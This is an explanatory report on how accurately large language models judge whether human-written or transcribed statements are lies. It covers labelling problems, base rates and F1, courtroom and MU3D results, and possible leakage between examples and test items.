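# How well large language models detect lies in text, and why accuracy varies between datasets

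## What it means to detect a lie in text, and how accuracy is measured

Deception detection is the task of deciding whether a statement is a deliberate attempt to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. Psychologists have run experiments since the 1940s on how well people do this. Attempts to have computers do it from the words alone are mostly more recent. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from the past 25 years. Many of the earlier programs counted certain kinds of words. Since about 2022, researchers have also used large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then carry out written instructions. The researcher gives the model a statement, typed or transcribed from speech, and asks whether it is truthful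 or deceptive.

How accurately a language model detects lies depends heavily on the material. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which was right about nearly 80% of transcripts from courtroom trials but only about 56% of short talks about people the speaker liked or disliked. Random guessing would give 50%. The gap could come from the lies themselves, from how researchers collected and labelled them, or partly from chance. Working out which requires some care with definitions and numbers.

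### Lies, mistakes and misleading truths

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes a traditional definition under which a person lies if they make a statement to someone else, believe it to be false, and intend the other person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. Under the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

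A false statement is not deceptive if the writer believes it. *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) gives the example of a person who firmly believes that the Earth is flat and argues for it with no intention to deceive. The same argument is deceptive if the writer knows better. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) uses this pair of writers to illustrate its definition of deception. Under that definition, two identical texts can carry opposite labels, and nobody who sees only the text could get both right.

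People can also deceive without lying. Suppose Mary went on a date with her ex last night. When her boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, she answers, truthfully, that her ex has been ill for a fortnight. Her answer is not a lie under the traditional definition, but it is deception under broader definitions from psychology, which cover any deliberate attempt to create a belief the speaker considers untrue. Research on automated detection mostly adopts the broader idea but tests a narrower one. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 184 studied plain fabrication.

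Lie detection is easy to confuse with three related tasks. Fact-checking tests whether a claim is true, whatever the speaker believes. AI-text detection tries to identify whether a person or an AI wrote a text, whether or not it is honest. Research on lies told by AI systems studies cases where the model may be lying, whereas in this report the model judges whether a person is lying.

### How a statement gets its label

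To score a judge, researchers need to know which statements are lies. The basis for that knowledge is called the ground truth. It cannot come from readers' guesses, which are often wrong.

The most common solution is to instruct participants either to tell the truth or to make something up, and to label each text according to the instruction. These labels are reliable only if participants follow the instructions, and Loconte and colleagues cite evidence that people draw on things that really happened to them when they make up accounts. In a variant without these instructions, researchers ask writers to argue for a claim, ask them separately what they believe, and label the text deceptive where the two conflict.

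Labels are more reliable when they rest on an event that somebody can check. For example, participants may describe an object or a video that the experimenter has also seen, or carry out a mock crime. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) had people tell one true and one invented story about a bad experience. They chose speakers whom their research assistants knew personally, so that the true stories could be verified. Loconte and colleagues found checkable labels in only 36 of the 289 reports.

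Outside the laboratory, researchers have less direct evidence of who lied. For trial testimony, they use the verdict, labelling a defendant's words deceptive if the court found the defendant guilty. The stakes are real, but the court's mistakes become errors in the labels. For reviews, they often rely on the source, counting reviews on a travel site as truthful and reviews by writers paid to invent them as deceptive. The two groups may then differ in ways unrelated to lying, a problem known as a data-origin confound. Games are easier to label because the rules usually make clear who was bluffing. Flawed labels can make a detector appear less accurate than it is, or sometimes more accurate.

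### What might give a lie away

Any attempt to detect lies in text assumes that lying leaves traces in the wording. Psychologists call such a trace a cue, and most cues in use come from a few theories.

Reality monitoring is the idea that true accounts should contain more sights, sounds, places and times than invented ones, because people perceived the events they remember but had to think up the ones they invent. The cognitive load theory is that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so liars should use shorter, simpler sentences and fewer words such as "except" and "without". The verifiability approach is based on the idea that liars avoid details that somebody could check, such as names and addresses. Another theory is that liars distance themselves from their words by using "I" less and "they" more.

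Levine's truth-default theory, described in *Deception and Deception Detection*, holds that people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. Levine argues that this is sensible because most communication is honest, but it also means that people miss many lies.

Individual cues to deception are weak. Bogaard and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 158 verbal and nonverbal cues, nearly three quarters of which had no relation to deception. Verifiable detail is one of the better cues, but Loconte and colleagues calculate that a judge using it alone would separate truths from lies with just under 60% accuracy.

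### Ways of putting the question to a model

In zero-shot prompting, the model receives a statement and an instruction, but no labelled examples. The statement might be "I left work at six, caught the number 12 bus and was home before the news started", and the instruction might be "Decide whether the speaker is truthful or deceptive. Answer with one word." Miah and colleagues used a longer prompt of this kind, which casts the model as an expert judge and tells it to consider linguistic cues, context and logical consistency.

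Few-shot prompting adds other, labelled statements to the prompt. Before the statement about the bus, the model might see "I was at my sister's all evening" marked deceptive and "I fell asleep on the sofa" marked truthful. Miah and colleagues tried between two and ten examples. A researcher can choose the examples at random or use similarity-based selection, in which a program picks the labelled statements closest to the new one in wording or meaning. For the bus statement, these would probably be other accounts of getting home. The examples affect only the current answer and don't change the model itself.

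To fine-tune a model, a researcher trains it further on labelled statements, often hundreds of them, which adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The test must then use statements that were not in the training set. Miah and colleagues cut each dataset into four parts, trained on three, tested on the fourth, and rotated the parts. But Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019), in *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, found that 81% of recent legal psychology studies that reported accuracy had fitted their method and scored it on the same data. Their simulations showed that in small samples this can make a worthless tool look valid.

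In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For example, it might write that the speaker gives a bus number and a time, that both can be checked, and that nobody else appears in the story, and then answer "truthful". When Miah and colleagues wanted reasons, they mostly had the model give its verdict first and justify it afterwards. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so the reasons it writes can influence the verdict only if they come first.

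### What the scores mean

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It combines accuracy on truths, the share of honest statements that the judge accepts, with accuracy on lies, the share of lies that it catches. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other just by favoring one verdict. Levine measures truth bias as the share of all statements judged honest. A judge that calls 85% of statements honest when half are lies has a strong truth bias. A judge with a lie bias tends to call statements lies.

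Overall accuracy therefore depends on the base rate, the share of lies in the set. Levine gives the relation, which he worked out with Hee Sun Park:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of truths and catches 20% of lies. On 1,000 statements split evenly between truths and lies, it classifies 450 truths and 100 lies correctly, so its accuracy is 55%. If only one statement in ten is a lie, it classifies 810 truths and 20 lies correctly, and its accuracy rises to 83%.

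| | 500 truths, 500 lies | 900 truths, 100 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Truths accepted | 450 | 810 |
| Truths called lies | 50 | 90 |
| Lies caught | 100 | 20 |
| Lies missed | 400 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 83% |
| Share of accusations that are right | 67% | 18% |
| Accuracy of always answering "true" | 50% | 90% |

The judge is equally skilled in both columns. Its score is 28 points higher in the right-hand column because there are more truths to accept, but most of its accusations there are wrong, since 90 of the 110 people it calls liars are honest. A rule that never accuses anybody would score 90%. Trained classifiers have the same problem. Loconte and colleagues estimate that where one class makes up 90% of a dataset, the average model gets 83.6% right, which is worse than always choosing the more common class.

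Most datasets for this task contain roughly equal numbers of lies and truthful statements, so guessing would score about 50%. Because of this balance, a good benchmark result is a poor guide to how often a model would be right when it labels a statement a lie in a setting where lies are rare.

The F1 score is a partial remedy. For lies, it combines recall (the share of lies that the judge catches) with precision (the share of its accusations that are right):

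F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation is then done for truths, and the overall figure is the average of the two. In the balanced set above, the judge has a precision of 67% and a recall of 20% on lies, so its F1 on lies is 31%. Its F1 on truths is 67%. The average is 49%, below the accuracy of 55%, because missing most of one class lowers the average F1 more than it lowers accuracy. In the set with one lie in ten, the judge's average F1 is 55%, compared with 47% for always answering "true", so the judge ranks higher on F1 even though it ranks lower on accuracy.

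When a paper does not report results for truths and lies separately, a gap between accuracy and F1 is a useful warning sign that the model favours one verdict. In the tests by Miah and colleagues, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 52.4% and an F1 of 44.0% on the talks about acquaintances, with no examples in the prompt. It would get figures like these if it were right about roughly 91% of one class and 14% of the other. We can tell from the two figures that it gave one verdict far more often than the other, but not which one.

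Luck also affects accuracy. A judge that guesses at random will rarely score exactly 50%, and its score can stray further on a smaller dataset. On a balanced set of n statements, its score will fall within 1.96 × √(0.25/n) of 50% about 95% of the time. That margin is about 9 percentage points for the 121 statements in the courtroom dataset that Miah and colleagues used, 5.5 points for their 320 talks about acquaintances, and 2.5 points for their 1,600 hotel reviews. A score of 57% is therefore within the range expected from guessing on the courtroom set, borderline but probably better than guessing on the talks, and clearly better than guessing on the reviews.

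If anything, these margins are too narrow. They are calculated as if every statement were independent, but some speakers in the courtroom set contribute several. They also apply to one judge tested once. A study that tries a dozen combinations of prompt and examples and reports the best will quite often beat 50% by a few points, even if none of the combinations works. Small differences between models may also be due to chance, since five points on the courtroom set is only six statements.

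### How well people do

The usual human baseline is 54% accuracy, from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell strangers' lies from truths without training or aids. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages lasting a little under a minute. The average is only slightly above chance, but with so many judges the difference is not in doubt. Accuracy also varied little between groups. Half of them scored between 50% and 58%, and the best of the 292 groups that gave true-or-false verdicts reached 73%.

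People were right about 61% of truths and 48% of lies, and judged 57% of messages to be true. This is a truth bias, but a milder one than that of the judge in the table. Bond and DePaulo also found that groups who caught more lies tended to believe fewer truths. The groups differed much more in how readily they called a message a lie than in how well they could tell lies from truths.

Most of these judges watched or listened to the speaker, while a language model usually gets only the words. Their results can still be fairly compared, because in experiments that varied the medium, people with a written transcript did about as well as people with sound or with sound and picture. People who got the picture without the sound did worse. Bogaard and colleagues had 246 people each judge eight personal stories as transcripts, recordings or videos. They also found that the format made no significant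 difference, and in every format people were better at recognising truths than lies.

The 54% figure applies to sets in which about half of the messages are lies. If people judged statements the same way where only one in ten was a lie, their accuracy would rise to about 60%, but only about 12% of the statements they called lies would be lies.

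## Courtroom testimony

GPT-4o scored nearly 80% on transcripts from the Real-Life Trial Dataset, which researchers at the University of Michigan compiled in 2015 from public recordings. It contains 121 video clips, 61 labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. The clips average 28 seconds and the transcripts 66 words. Crowd workers transcribed the speaker's words, including every "um" and "uh", but left out the lawyers' questions. Some clips show court testimony, while others show police interrogations or statements from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. According to *SVC 2026* (2026), a competition that uses the dataset, some clips also come from television programmes about crime.

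Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2022), several of whom built the dataset, explain its labels in *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*. When a trial ended in a guilty verdict, they took deceptive clips from the defendant and truthful clips from witnesses. In some cases, they took both from one suspect, using a denial of the crime as the deceptive clip and answers about facts the police had verified as the truthful one. A witness's testimony counts as truthful if police investigations confirmed it and as deceptive if it supported a guilty suspect. Statements by people who were later exonerated count as truthful.

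DeCour is an Italian collection of transcripts from 35 criminal hearings, in which judges, prosecutors and lawyers question a witness or defendant. Each utterance is labelled true, false or uncertain. In *Semantics of Subterfuge*, Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026) tested language models on both collections. They dropped DeCour's uncertain utterances, which left 2,147 (1,202 true and 945 false). Most are a single sentence, and the average length is about 15 words.

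### What a verdict proves

A guilty verdict is much stronger evidence that the defendant committed the crime than that a particular half-minute of speech was a lie. Şen and colleagues print one transcript labelled deceptive in which a man says he had "absolutely nothing to do with her disappearance", then says he telephoned another woman and told her that he was married and that Laci had disappeared. The speaker is evidently Scott Peterson, whom a California jury convicted in 2004 of murdering his wife Laci. If the jury was right, the denial was a lie. But he was married and his wife had disappeared, and the clip's single label covers these facts as well as the denial.

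Miah and colleagues quote a clip labelled deceptive in which the speaker apologises to the family of a "fun loving Uncle". The apology may have been insincere, but a verdict can hardly show that. One of the models called the clip truthful, which counted as an error on the benchmark.

Şen and colleagues stopped trying to classify single clips because a trial's outcome doesn't show whether somebody lied at a particular stage of it. Instead, they combined each speaker's clips and tried to predict the trial's outcome for that person. This fits the evidence better, but it changes the task from detecting lies to guessing who was guilty.

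Courts also make mistakes. They convicted the speakers in the Innocence Project clips, who were later cleared, so researchers labelling the same words a few years earlier would have labelled them deceptive. An acquittal doesn't prove honesty either, since it may only mean that the prosecution failed to prove its case. The testimony can also influence the verdict. If jurors tend to convict defendants who sound evasive, the labels partly reflect who sounded evasive, and a model with the same bias will score well because of it.

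Another problem is that many of the deceptive clips show defendants and many of the truthful ones show witnesses, and the two groups have different things to talk about. When Şen and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they indicated deception, "not" came first, and "no", "any" and "never" also ranked high. Words such as "when", "years" and "started" indicated truth. The researchers think this is because deceptive speakers were denying accusations while truthful ones were explaining past events, but an innocent defendant would have to deny accusations too.

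This makes it hard to interpret the reasons language models give. Miah and colleagues found that LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, cited specific detail in its explanations for 29 trial clips and was right about 86% of them. GPT-4o cited it for 26 clips and was right about 73%. Honest people may well give more detail, as reality monitoring theory predicts, but a witness describing a robbery will also give more detail than a defendant denying one, whether or not either is lying.

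### Accuracy on the trial clips

Miah and colleagues tested three language models from 2024 on the transcripts alone. The table gives the models' accuracy, averaged over three runs. For prompts with examples, they tried different numbers of examples, and the table shows the best result. The similar examples include equal numbers of truthful and deceptive clips.

| Model | No examples | Random examples | Similar, balanced examples | Fine-tuned |
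|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.7% | 79.6% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 71.7% | 75.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 69.6% |
| RoBERTa | not tested | not tested | not tested | 76.3% |

GPT-4o got about 82 of the 121 clips right without examples, 87 with random ones and 96 with similar ones. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, matched it without examples but gained much less from them. LLaMA started near chance and gained most of its improvement from random examples. Its F1 with similar examples was 71.1%. (The paper's main table prints 77.11, apparently a misprint, since the detailed table has 71.11 for the same configuration.)

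RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, did nearly as well after fine-tuning as GPT-4o did with its best examples. The difference is about four clips, too few to show which model is better.

The most accurate system in the study was a neural network that used the picture and sound as well as the words. Its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 82.1% from the picture alone, so adding the words and voice let it classify fewer than two more clips correctly. More recently, *DecepGPT* (2026) reported 87.8% for a model that uses picture and sound. These results show that the clips contain information that helps a model tell lies from truth, but they don't show that this information is in the words.

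People who read the transcripts did somewhat worse than GPT-4o did when given examples. Three annotators working for Şen and colleagues averaged 64%, judging speakers rather than clips. Their scores may cover only 13 speakers. Şen and colleagues say the annotators labelled all the clips, which show 59 speakers, but every individual score they report is a multiple of 1/13, such as 7/13 or 9/13.

### A test with thirteen statements

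Samaradiwakara and colleagues reported an even larger benefit from examples. They used 80% of the clips for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. GPT-4o's F1 on the test clips rose from 41.6% with no examples to 84.6% with four similar examples, two truthful and two deceptive.

A tenth of 121 clips is about a dozen. The paper doesn't state the exact number, but readers can infer it from the scores. Three quite different models, T5-base, Phi-3-mini and Phi-4, all scored exactly 14.48% in at least one setting, as happens when models give the same answer every time.

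The calculation uses weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for truths and lies in proportion to how many there are of each. Suppose a model always gives one verdict, and a share p of the statements belongs to that class. Its recall for the class is 1 and its precision is p, so its F1 there is 2p/(1 + p). Its F1 for the other class is zero. The weighted average is therefore

weighted F1 = p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p)

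If 4 of 13 statements belong to the predicted class, p is 4/13 and the result is 14.48%. No other split of about a dozen statements gives that score.

GPT-4o's weighted F1 of 84.62% on this set likewise means 11 correct answers out of 13, and 41.59% means 6 out of 13. The apparent doubling of performance is a difference of five correct answers. The result of 11 out of 13 is itself compatible with a true accuracy between about 55% and 98%.

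The researchers recognized this risk and repeated the test with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the clips serves once as the test set. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 53.6% without examples to 78.1% with four similar ones, a gain of 24.5 points, which is still large but smaller than the earlier 43.

| Weighted F1 | 13 test clips | Ten-fold average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 41.6% | 53.6% |
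| GPT-4o, four similar examples | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, four similar examples | 70.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, four similar examples | 55.0% | 68.2% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 77.8% | 62.5% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 48.1% | 62.9% |

The two fine-tuned models in the table, BERT and DistilBERT, are small language models of nearly the same design. DistilBERT seemed to be 30 points better on a single split of 13 clips, but there was no real difference between them over all the clips, so choosing a model from that split would have been a matter of luck.

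The ten-fold figure for GPT-4o with examples is close to the F1 of 79.5% that Miah and colleagues found, even though the two teams used different prompts and numbers of examples. The two studies' results differ much more in the other conditions. GPT-4o without examples had an F1 of 67.6% in the earlier study and 53.6% in the later one. Fine-tuned RoBERTa had 76.2% in the earlier study and 62.3% in the later one, where it trained for 6 passes through the data instead of 20. So how much the examples help, and whether prompting beats fine-tuning, depends a good deal on which study's baselines one uses.

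The later study appeared in July 2026, but it tested models of the same generation as Miah and colleagues did. Neither benchmark shows how a current model would do on this testimony.

### The Italian hearings

DeCour allows a more reliable test because a tenth of its data contains about 215 utterances. Without examples, GPT-4o had a weighted F1 of 40.5%. Labeling every utterance true would score about 40.2% by the formula above. Four similar examples raised GPT-4o's score to 66.2%, and a more varied set of four raised it to 62.2%.

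Fine-tuned models did better here. DistilBERT scored highest, at 72.0%, and the other five scored between 68% and 71%. DistilBERT's 6-point lead over GPT-4o is roughly the margin of error for a dataset of this size, but all six models beat GPT-4o. The fine-tuned models had about 1,700 utterances to learn from, compared with fewer than 100 clips in the American dataset.

None of these scores is high. Many utterances in a hearing are presumably short answers like "No, I don't remember", and a reader who sees only those words would struggle to say whether they are a lie. The trial clips are about five times as long and often contain part of a story.

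DeCour also has an average of about 61 utterances per hearing. Samaradiwakara and colleagues do not mention keeping all of a hearing's utterances in either the training or the test data. If they split the utterances at random, nearly every test utterance had dozens of others from the same hearing in the training data. A model could then learn who was lying in that hearing, or which topics they lied about. The 72.0% may therefore overstate how well the model would do on a hearing it had never seen. GPT-4o's 66.2% may be too high for the same reason, since its examples came from the training data.

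### Why examples help so much

Examples improve a model's score partly by stopping it from giving the same verdict nearly every time. GPT-4o's score without examples on the 13 test clips is possible only if it gave one verdict 11 times and the other twice. With four examples, its verdicts matched the true proportions of lies and truths. A model can improve a lot in this way without getting any better at telling a particular lie from a particular truth.

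This can't be the whole explanation. In the tests by Miah and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 without examples were almost identical, so it didn't strongly favor one verdict. Random examples added only 4 points, and choosing similar examples added another 8. Similarity seems to matter on these clips, at least for GPT-4o, but it is unclear what useful information the similar clips provide.

Labelled examples may show the model how truthful and deceptive people talk in comparable situations, which would be a real improvement in lie detection. But they may also come from the same speaker or case as the testimony being judged, and then the model could recognise the case and copy the label.

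Some speakers appear in more than one of the 121 clips. *SVC 2026* counts 56 speakers, and Şen and colleagues count 59, of whom they class only 24 as deceptive. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Deception Detection in Videos*, count 58, many of whom are deceptive in all their clips or truthful in all of them. They warn that a detector trained and tested on clips of the same person may simply learn to recognise people. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2018) give a similar warning in *Face-Focused Cross-Stream Network for Deception Detection in Videos*. None of these papers gives the number of trials, which must be smaller than the number of speakers because defendants and witnesses often come from the same trial. Wu and colleagues say only that some trials supply many more clips than others.

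Those warnings were about video, where a system can recognise a face. In a transcript, it can recognise names and events instead. In two of the transcripts that Miah and colleagues quote, the speaker mentions her husband and somebody called Hemy. The two are probably from the same case and perhaps from the same woman. A program that looks for similar texts would probably pair them.

Neither study's description rules this out. Miah and colleagues balanced the labels across the four parts of their data and took examples only from the parts not being tested, but they don't mention keeping each speaker's clips in the same part. If the split was otherwise random, any other clip by the same speaker had about a three in four chance of being available as an example. Balancing the labels prevents the model from simply choosing the more common label among the examples, but the model could still use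 the fact that the example about Hemy is labeled deceptive.

Samaradiwakara and colleagues also tried choosing more varied examples, which lowered GPT-4o's ten-fold score only slightly, from 78.1% to 75.0%. Their method starts with the single most similar clip, so the varied examples could still include one from the same speaker, and the small drop doesn't show that close matches are unimportant.

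One result is mild evidence against copying. When Miah and colleagues picked the ten most similar clips regardless of label, only about five had the same label as the clip being classified, as expected by chance. If the search were mostly finding other clips by the same speaker, more labels should have matched. However, the average speaker has only two clips, so the effect on a list of ten would be small. Finding clips of truthful witnesses from a lying defendant's trial would also reduce the number of matches. The result makes widespread copying unlikely, but copying could still have affected a few clips, and the 8-point gain amounts to only nine or ten clips.

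The best evidence would come from a test in which no speaker appears in both the examples and the test set. Researchers have run such tests with older methods, and the results on text were poor. Şen and colleagues reached 64.4% accuracy using word counts from the manual transcripts. Calling every speaker truthful would have given 59.3%, or three fewer speakers correct. Automatic transcripts gave 71.8% despite being full of errors, but they also included the interviewers' questions, which may have helped to show who was on trial. Wu and colleagues tried seven kinds of classifier on the transcripts, and the best scored 0.66 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5.

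GPT-4o would not necessarily fall to the same level, because word counts capture much less of a text than a modern language model does. Separating speakers also doesn't always lead to low scores. Ding and colleagues did so and still reported 97% for a system that used picture, sound and words, although the picture alone gave 93%.

GPT-4o may also have been trained on coverage of some of these cases. The dataset includes the trial of Jodi Arias, whose conviction for killing her former boyfriend was news around the world and was surely covered in the internet text used to train the model. In the Peterson transcript, the name "Laci" would be enough to identify the case. Şen and colleagues checked for this problem in their human annotators by asking afterwards whether they had known any of the trials, and the annotators said they had not.

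Memory alone can't explain GPT-4o's results, because the model would then have done about as well without examples as with them. Without examples, its accuracy was 67.6% in the earlier study, and its F1 on the 13 test clips in the later study reached 71.7% when it reasoned before answering. Both figures are below its best scores with similar examples. Memory could still account for some correct answers, and examples from the same trial might make a case easier to recognise. Neither study reports a test with the names removed, or one in which no example comes from the same trial as the clip being judged. Both tests would take little compute to run on 121 short transcripts.

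## Statements about liked and disliked acquaintances

Every speaker in the Miami University Deception Detection Database (MU3D) both lies and tells the truth, unlike in the courtroom clips, where the liars and truth-tellers are mostly different people talking about different things. *Miami University Deception Detection Database* (Lloyd, Deska and colleagues, 2017) describes 320 videos of 80 people (20 each of Black women, Black men, White women and White men), each of whom made four statements about people they knew. The videos are free to researchers who sign an agreement.

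In *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars* (ten Brinke, Raymundo and colleagues, 2023), each speaker talked truthfully about someone they liked and someone they disliked. They also described the liked person as if they disliked them, and the disliked person as if they liked them. An experimenter gave the speaker a prompt, left the cubicle, and came back 45 seconds later to stop the webcam. The speakers' average age was about 20.

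| | About the liked person | About the disliked person |
|---|---|---|
| Positive statement (claims to like them) | Truth | Lie |
| Negative statement (claims to dislike them) | Lie | Truth |

With this design, a judge that believes every positive statement and rejects every negative one will score exactly 50%. So will a judge that trusts some speakers and distrusts others, or one that believes everything said about a particular acquaintance. To do better, the judge has to find some sign that what speakers say doesn't match what they feel.

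The labels still depend on speakers following instructions, since nobody else could check how they felt. Someone with mixed feelings about a flatmate could criticise them sincerely when asked to lie. A lie can also consist largely of facts, as when a speaker who dislikes a colleague truthfully praises their punctuality. The lies are also low-stakes, because speakers faced few consequences for lying badly.

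The statements rarely contain anything a judge could verify. To protect the participants, Philosophy bear (2026) imitates the statements' style with made-up examples in the blog post *Lie detection and language models*. In one, the speaker complains about a man who "just only wants to get drunk with his bros" and thinks too highly of himself. Human observers who watched the real videos judged 51.8% of them correctly, slightly below the usual 54%.

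### Prompting and fine-tuning

In tests by Miah and colleagues, GPT-4o did only slightly better than these observers when it had just the transcripts, scoring 52.4% without examples and 55.7% with the best selection of examples. The table shows accuracy for the models they fine-tuned or prompted with labelled examples.

| Model | Random examples | Similar examples, balanced | Similar examples, any label | Fine-tuned |
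|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2% | 55.1% | 55.7% | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.2% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 66.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 54.8% | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa | not tested | not tested | not tested | 67.9% |

LLaMA's accuracy of 57.0% is slightly above the range expected from guessing, which ends at 55.5% for 320 statements. But Miah and colleagues tested each of three models with five different numbers of examples and three ways of choosing them. About one of those 45 combinations should exceed 55.5% by luck.

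Giving GPT-4o similar examples instead of random ones raised its score by 8 points on the trial clips, but by only 2.5 points on MU3D. One possible reason is that GPT-4o did better on the trial clips partly by copying the label of a close match, which doesn't work on MU3D. For any MU3D statement, the same speaker's other statement about the same acquaintance has the opposite label, as does the speaker's other statement in the same tone. The gain could also be smaller because the lies in MU3D leave fewer traces in the wording.

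Fine-tuning worked better. RoBERTa classified about 217 of the 320 statements correctly and Gemma 213, both well above chance, but fine-tuned LLaMA barely improved. As with the trial clips, the same speakers may have appeared in both the training and the test data. Here, though, recognising a speaker would not help a model by itself, because each speaker lied twice and told the truth twice. The model would also have to recognise the acquaintance and combine that with the tone of the statement.

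The words were also more useful than the picture, whereas the picture was more useful in the trial clips. One of the neural networks in the study reached 65.9% from the transcript alone, 62.2% from the sound and 55.2% from the picture, but only 62.3% from all three together. Miah and colleagues suggest that speakers telling "scripted" lies could hide the visible and audible signs, but ten Brinke and colleagues report that the speakers talked freely. A simpler explanation is that every speaker made all four statements in the same kind of setting, so the picture lacked clues such as whether someone was a defendant or a witness.

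The models' explanations for their verdicts suggest why prompting did so little. LLaMA cited specific detail in 52 explanations and was right in 58% of those cases, compared with 86% on the trial clips. It cited vagueness 16 times, called the speaker deceptive every time, and was wrong 11 times. One truthful speaker said of a former friend that "we stopped hanging out with him just because the, that whole reason". The speaker never explained the reason, and the model took that for evasion. People often talk like this when they have to speak for 45 seconds without notes.

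The models often misread affection too. Miah and colleagues quote two statements in which speakers sincerely praised someone they liked, and the model treated the warmth as exaggerated and therefore false. Elsewhere, models took strong emotion as a sign of honesty. Neither rule can do well here, because the speakers were told to sound fond of both a person they liked and a person they disliked.

Newer models have had similar trouble. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 200 of these statements to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average accuracy was between 50% and 54% whichever psychological theory the prompt contained, but the share of statements judged true ranged from 12% to 91%.

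### Why it is easier to judge a pair

In August 2026, Philosophy bear gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more recent OpenAI model, a different test, called a forced choice. The model saw two statements by the same speaker, both positive or both negative, and had to decide which was the lie. One of the 160 pairs was unusable because the speaker's supposedly positive statement was a copy of his negative one. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 110 of the other 159, or 69.2%. Guessing would average 50% and rarely exceed 58%.

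GPT-5.6 Sol's 69% accuracy at picking the lie from a pair may not carry over to single statements. Suppose exactly one of two statements is a lie, and a judge finds the first 90% likely to be true and the second 80%. If it judges them separately, it calls both true and gets one wrong. If it knows that exactly one is a lie, it picks the second, and if that choice is correct, it has classified both statements correctly. The forced choice removes the effect of truth bias and lie bias and gives the judge a second piece of evidence.

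A standard model from signal-detection theory shows how much difference this makes. It assumes that each statement gives the judge an impression of honesty, which can be expressed as a number. The numbers for truths and for lies each follow a bell curve of the same width, but the average for truths is higher by s standard deviations. A judge who sees one statement does best to put the dividing line halfway between the two averages. Its accuracy is then

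single-statement accuracy = Φ(s/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. In a pair, the judge picks the statement that seems less honest, and it is wrong only if the lie happens to seem more honest than the truth. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so

pair accuracy = Φ(s/√2)

A pair accuracy of 69.2% gives s = 0.71, and the first formula then gives 64% accuracy for single statements. Under this model, that is the highest accuracy GPT-5.6 Sol could reach, with the dividing line in the ideal place. It would score lower if it called too many statements true.

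The same statistical model can also convert scores on single statements into accuracy on pairs. GPT-4o's scores without examples imply that it correctly classified roughly 91% of one class and 14% of the other. That gives an s of about 0.26, which corresponds to 55% accuracy on single statements with no bias and 57% on pairs. So GPT-5.6 Sol was probably better than GPT-4o at telling these truths from lies, by something like 12 points on pairs, although the two were not given the same test.

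### Reading a model's activations

Philosophy bear got better results from a far smaller model by using its activations instead of asking it questions. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces for every word or part of a word, and later layers use them to predict the next word. A researcher can train a separate, much simpler program to predict something from the activations, such as whether a statement is a lie. If the program succeeds on new statements, the activations contain information related to lying, whether or not the model would use that information when asked for a verdict.

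The small model was Ministral-3-8B, from the French company Mistral. Philosophy bear used the base version, which has learned to continue texts but has had no further training in answering questions. The analysis went as follows:

1. Run each transcript through the model by itself, with no instructions.
2. Take the activations from the 17th layer, in the middle of the model, and average them over all the words. This gives 4,096 numbers per statement.
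3. Train a logistic regression on seven eighths of the speakers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that the statement is a lie.
4. Test it on the remaining speakers, and repeat until every speaker has been in the test group.

Philosophy bear fitted separate regressions for positive and negative statements, repeated the whole procedure with 21 random divisions of the speakers, and reported the median. For comparison, a simpler classifier used only how often each word appeared, giving more weight to words that are rare in the collection.

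| Method | Single statements | Pairs | Pairs, with the speaker's other pair labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on Ministral-3-8B activations | 74.8% | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| Classifier on word frequencies | 67.3% | 76.7% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | not reported | 69.2% | not reported |

The activation classifier labeled 238 of 318 single statements correctly. Its accuracy was 7 points higher than fine-tuned RoBERTa's, but part of the difference may come from treating positive and negative statements separately, which Philosophy bear finds works better than training one classifier on both.

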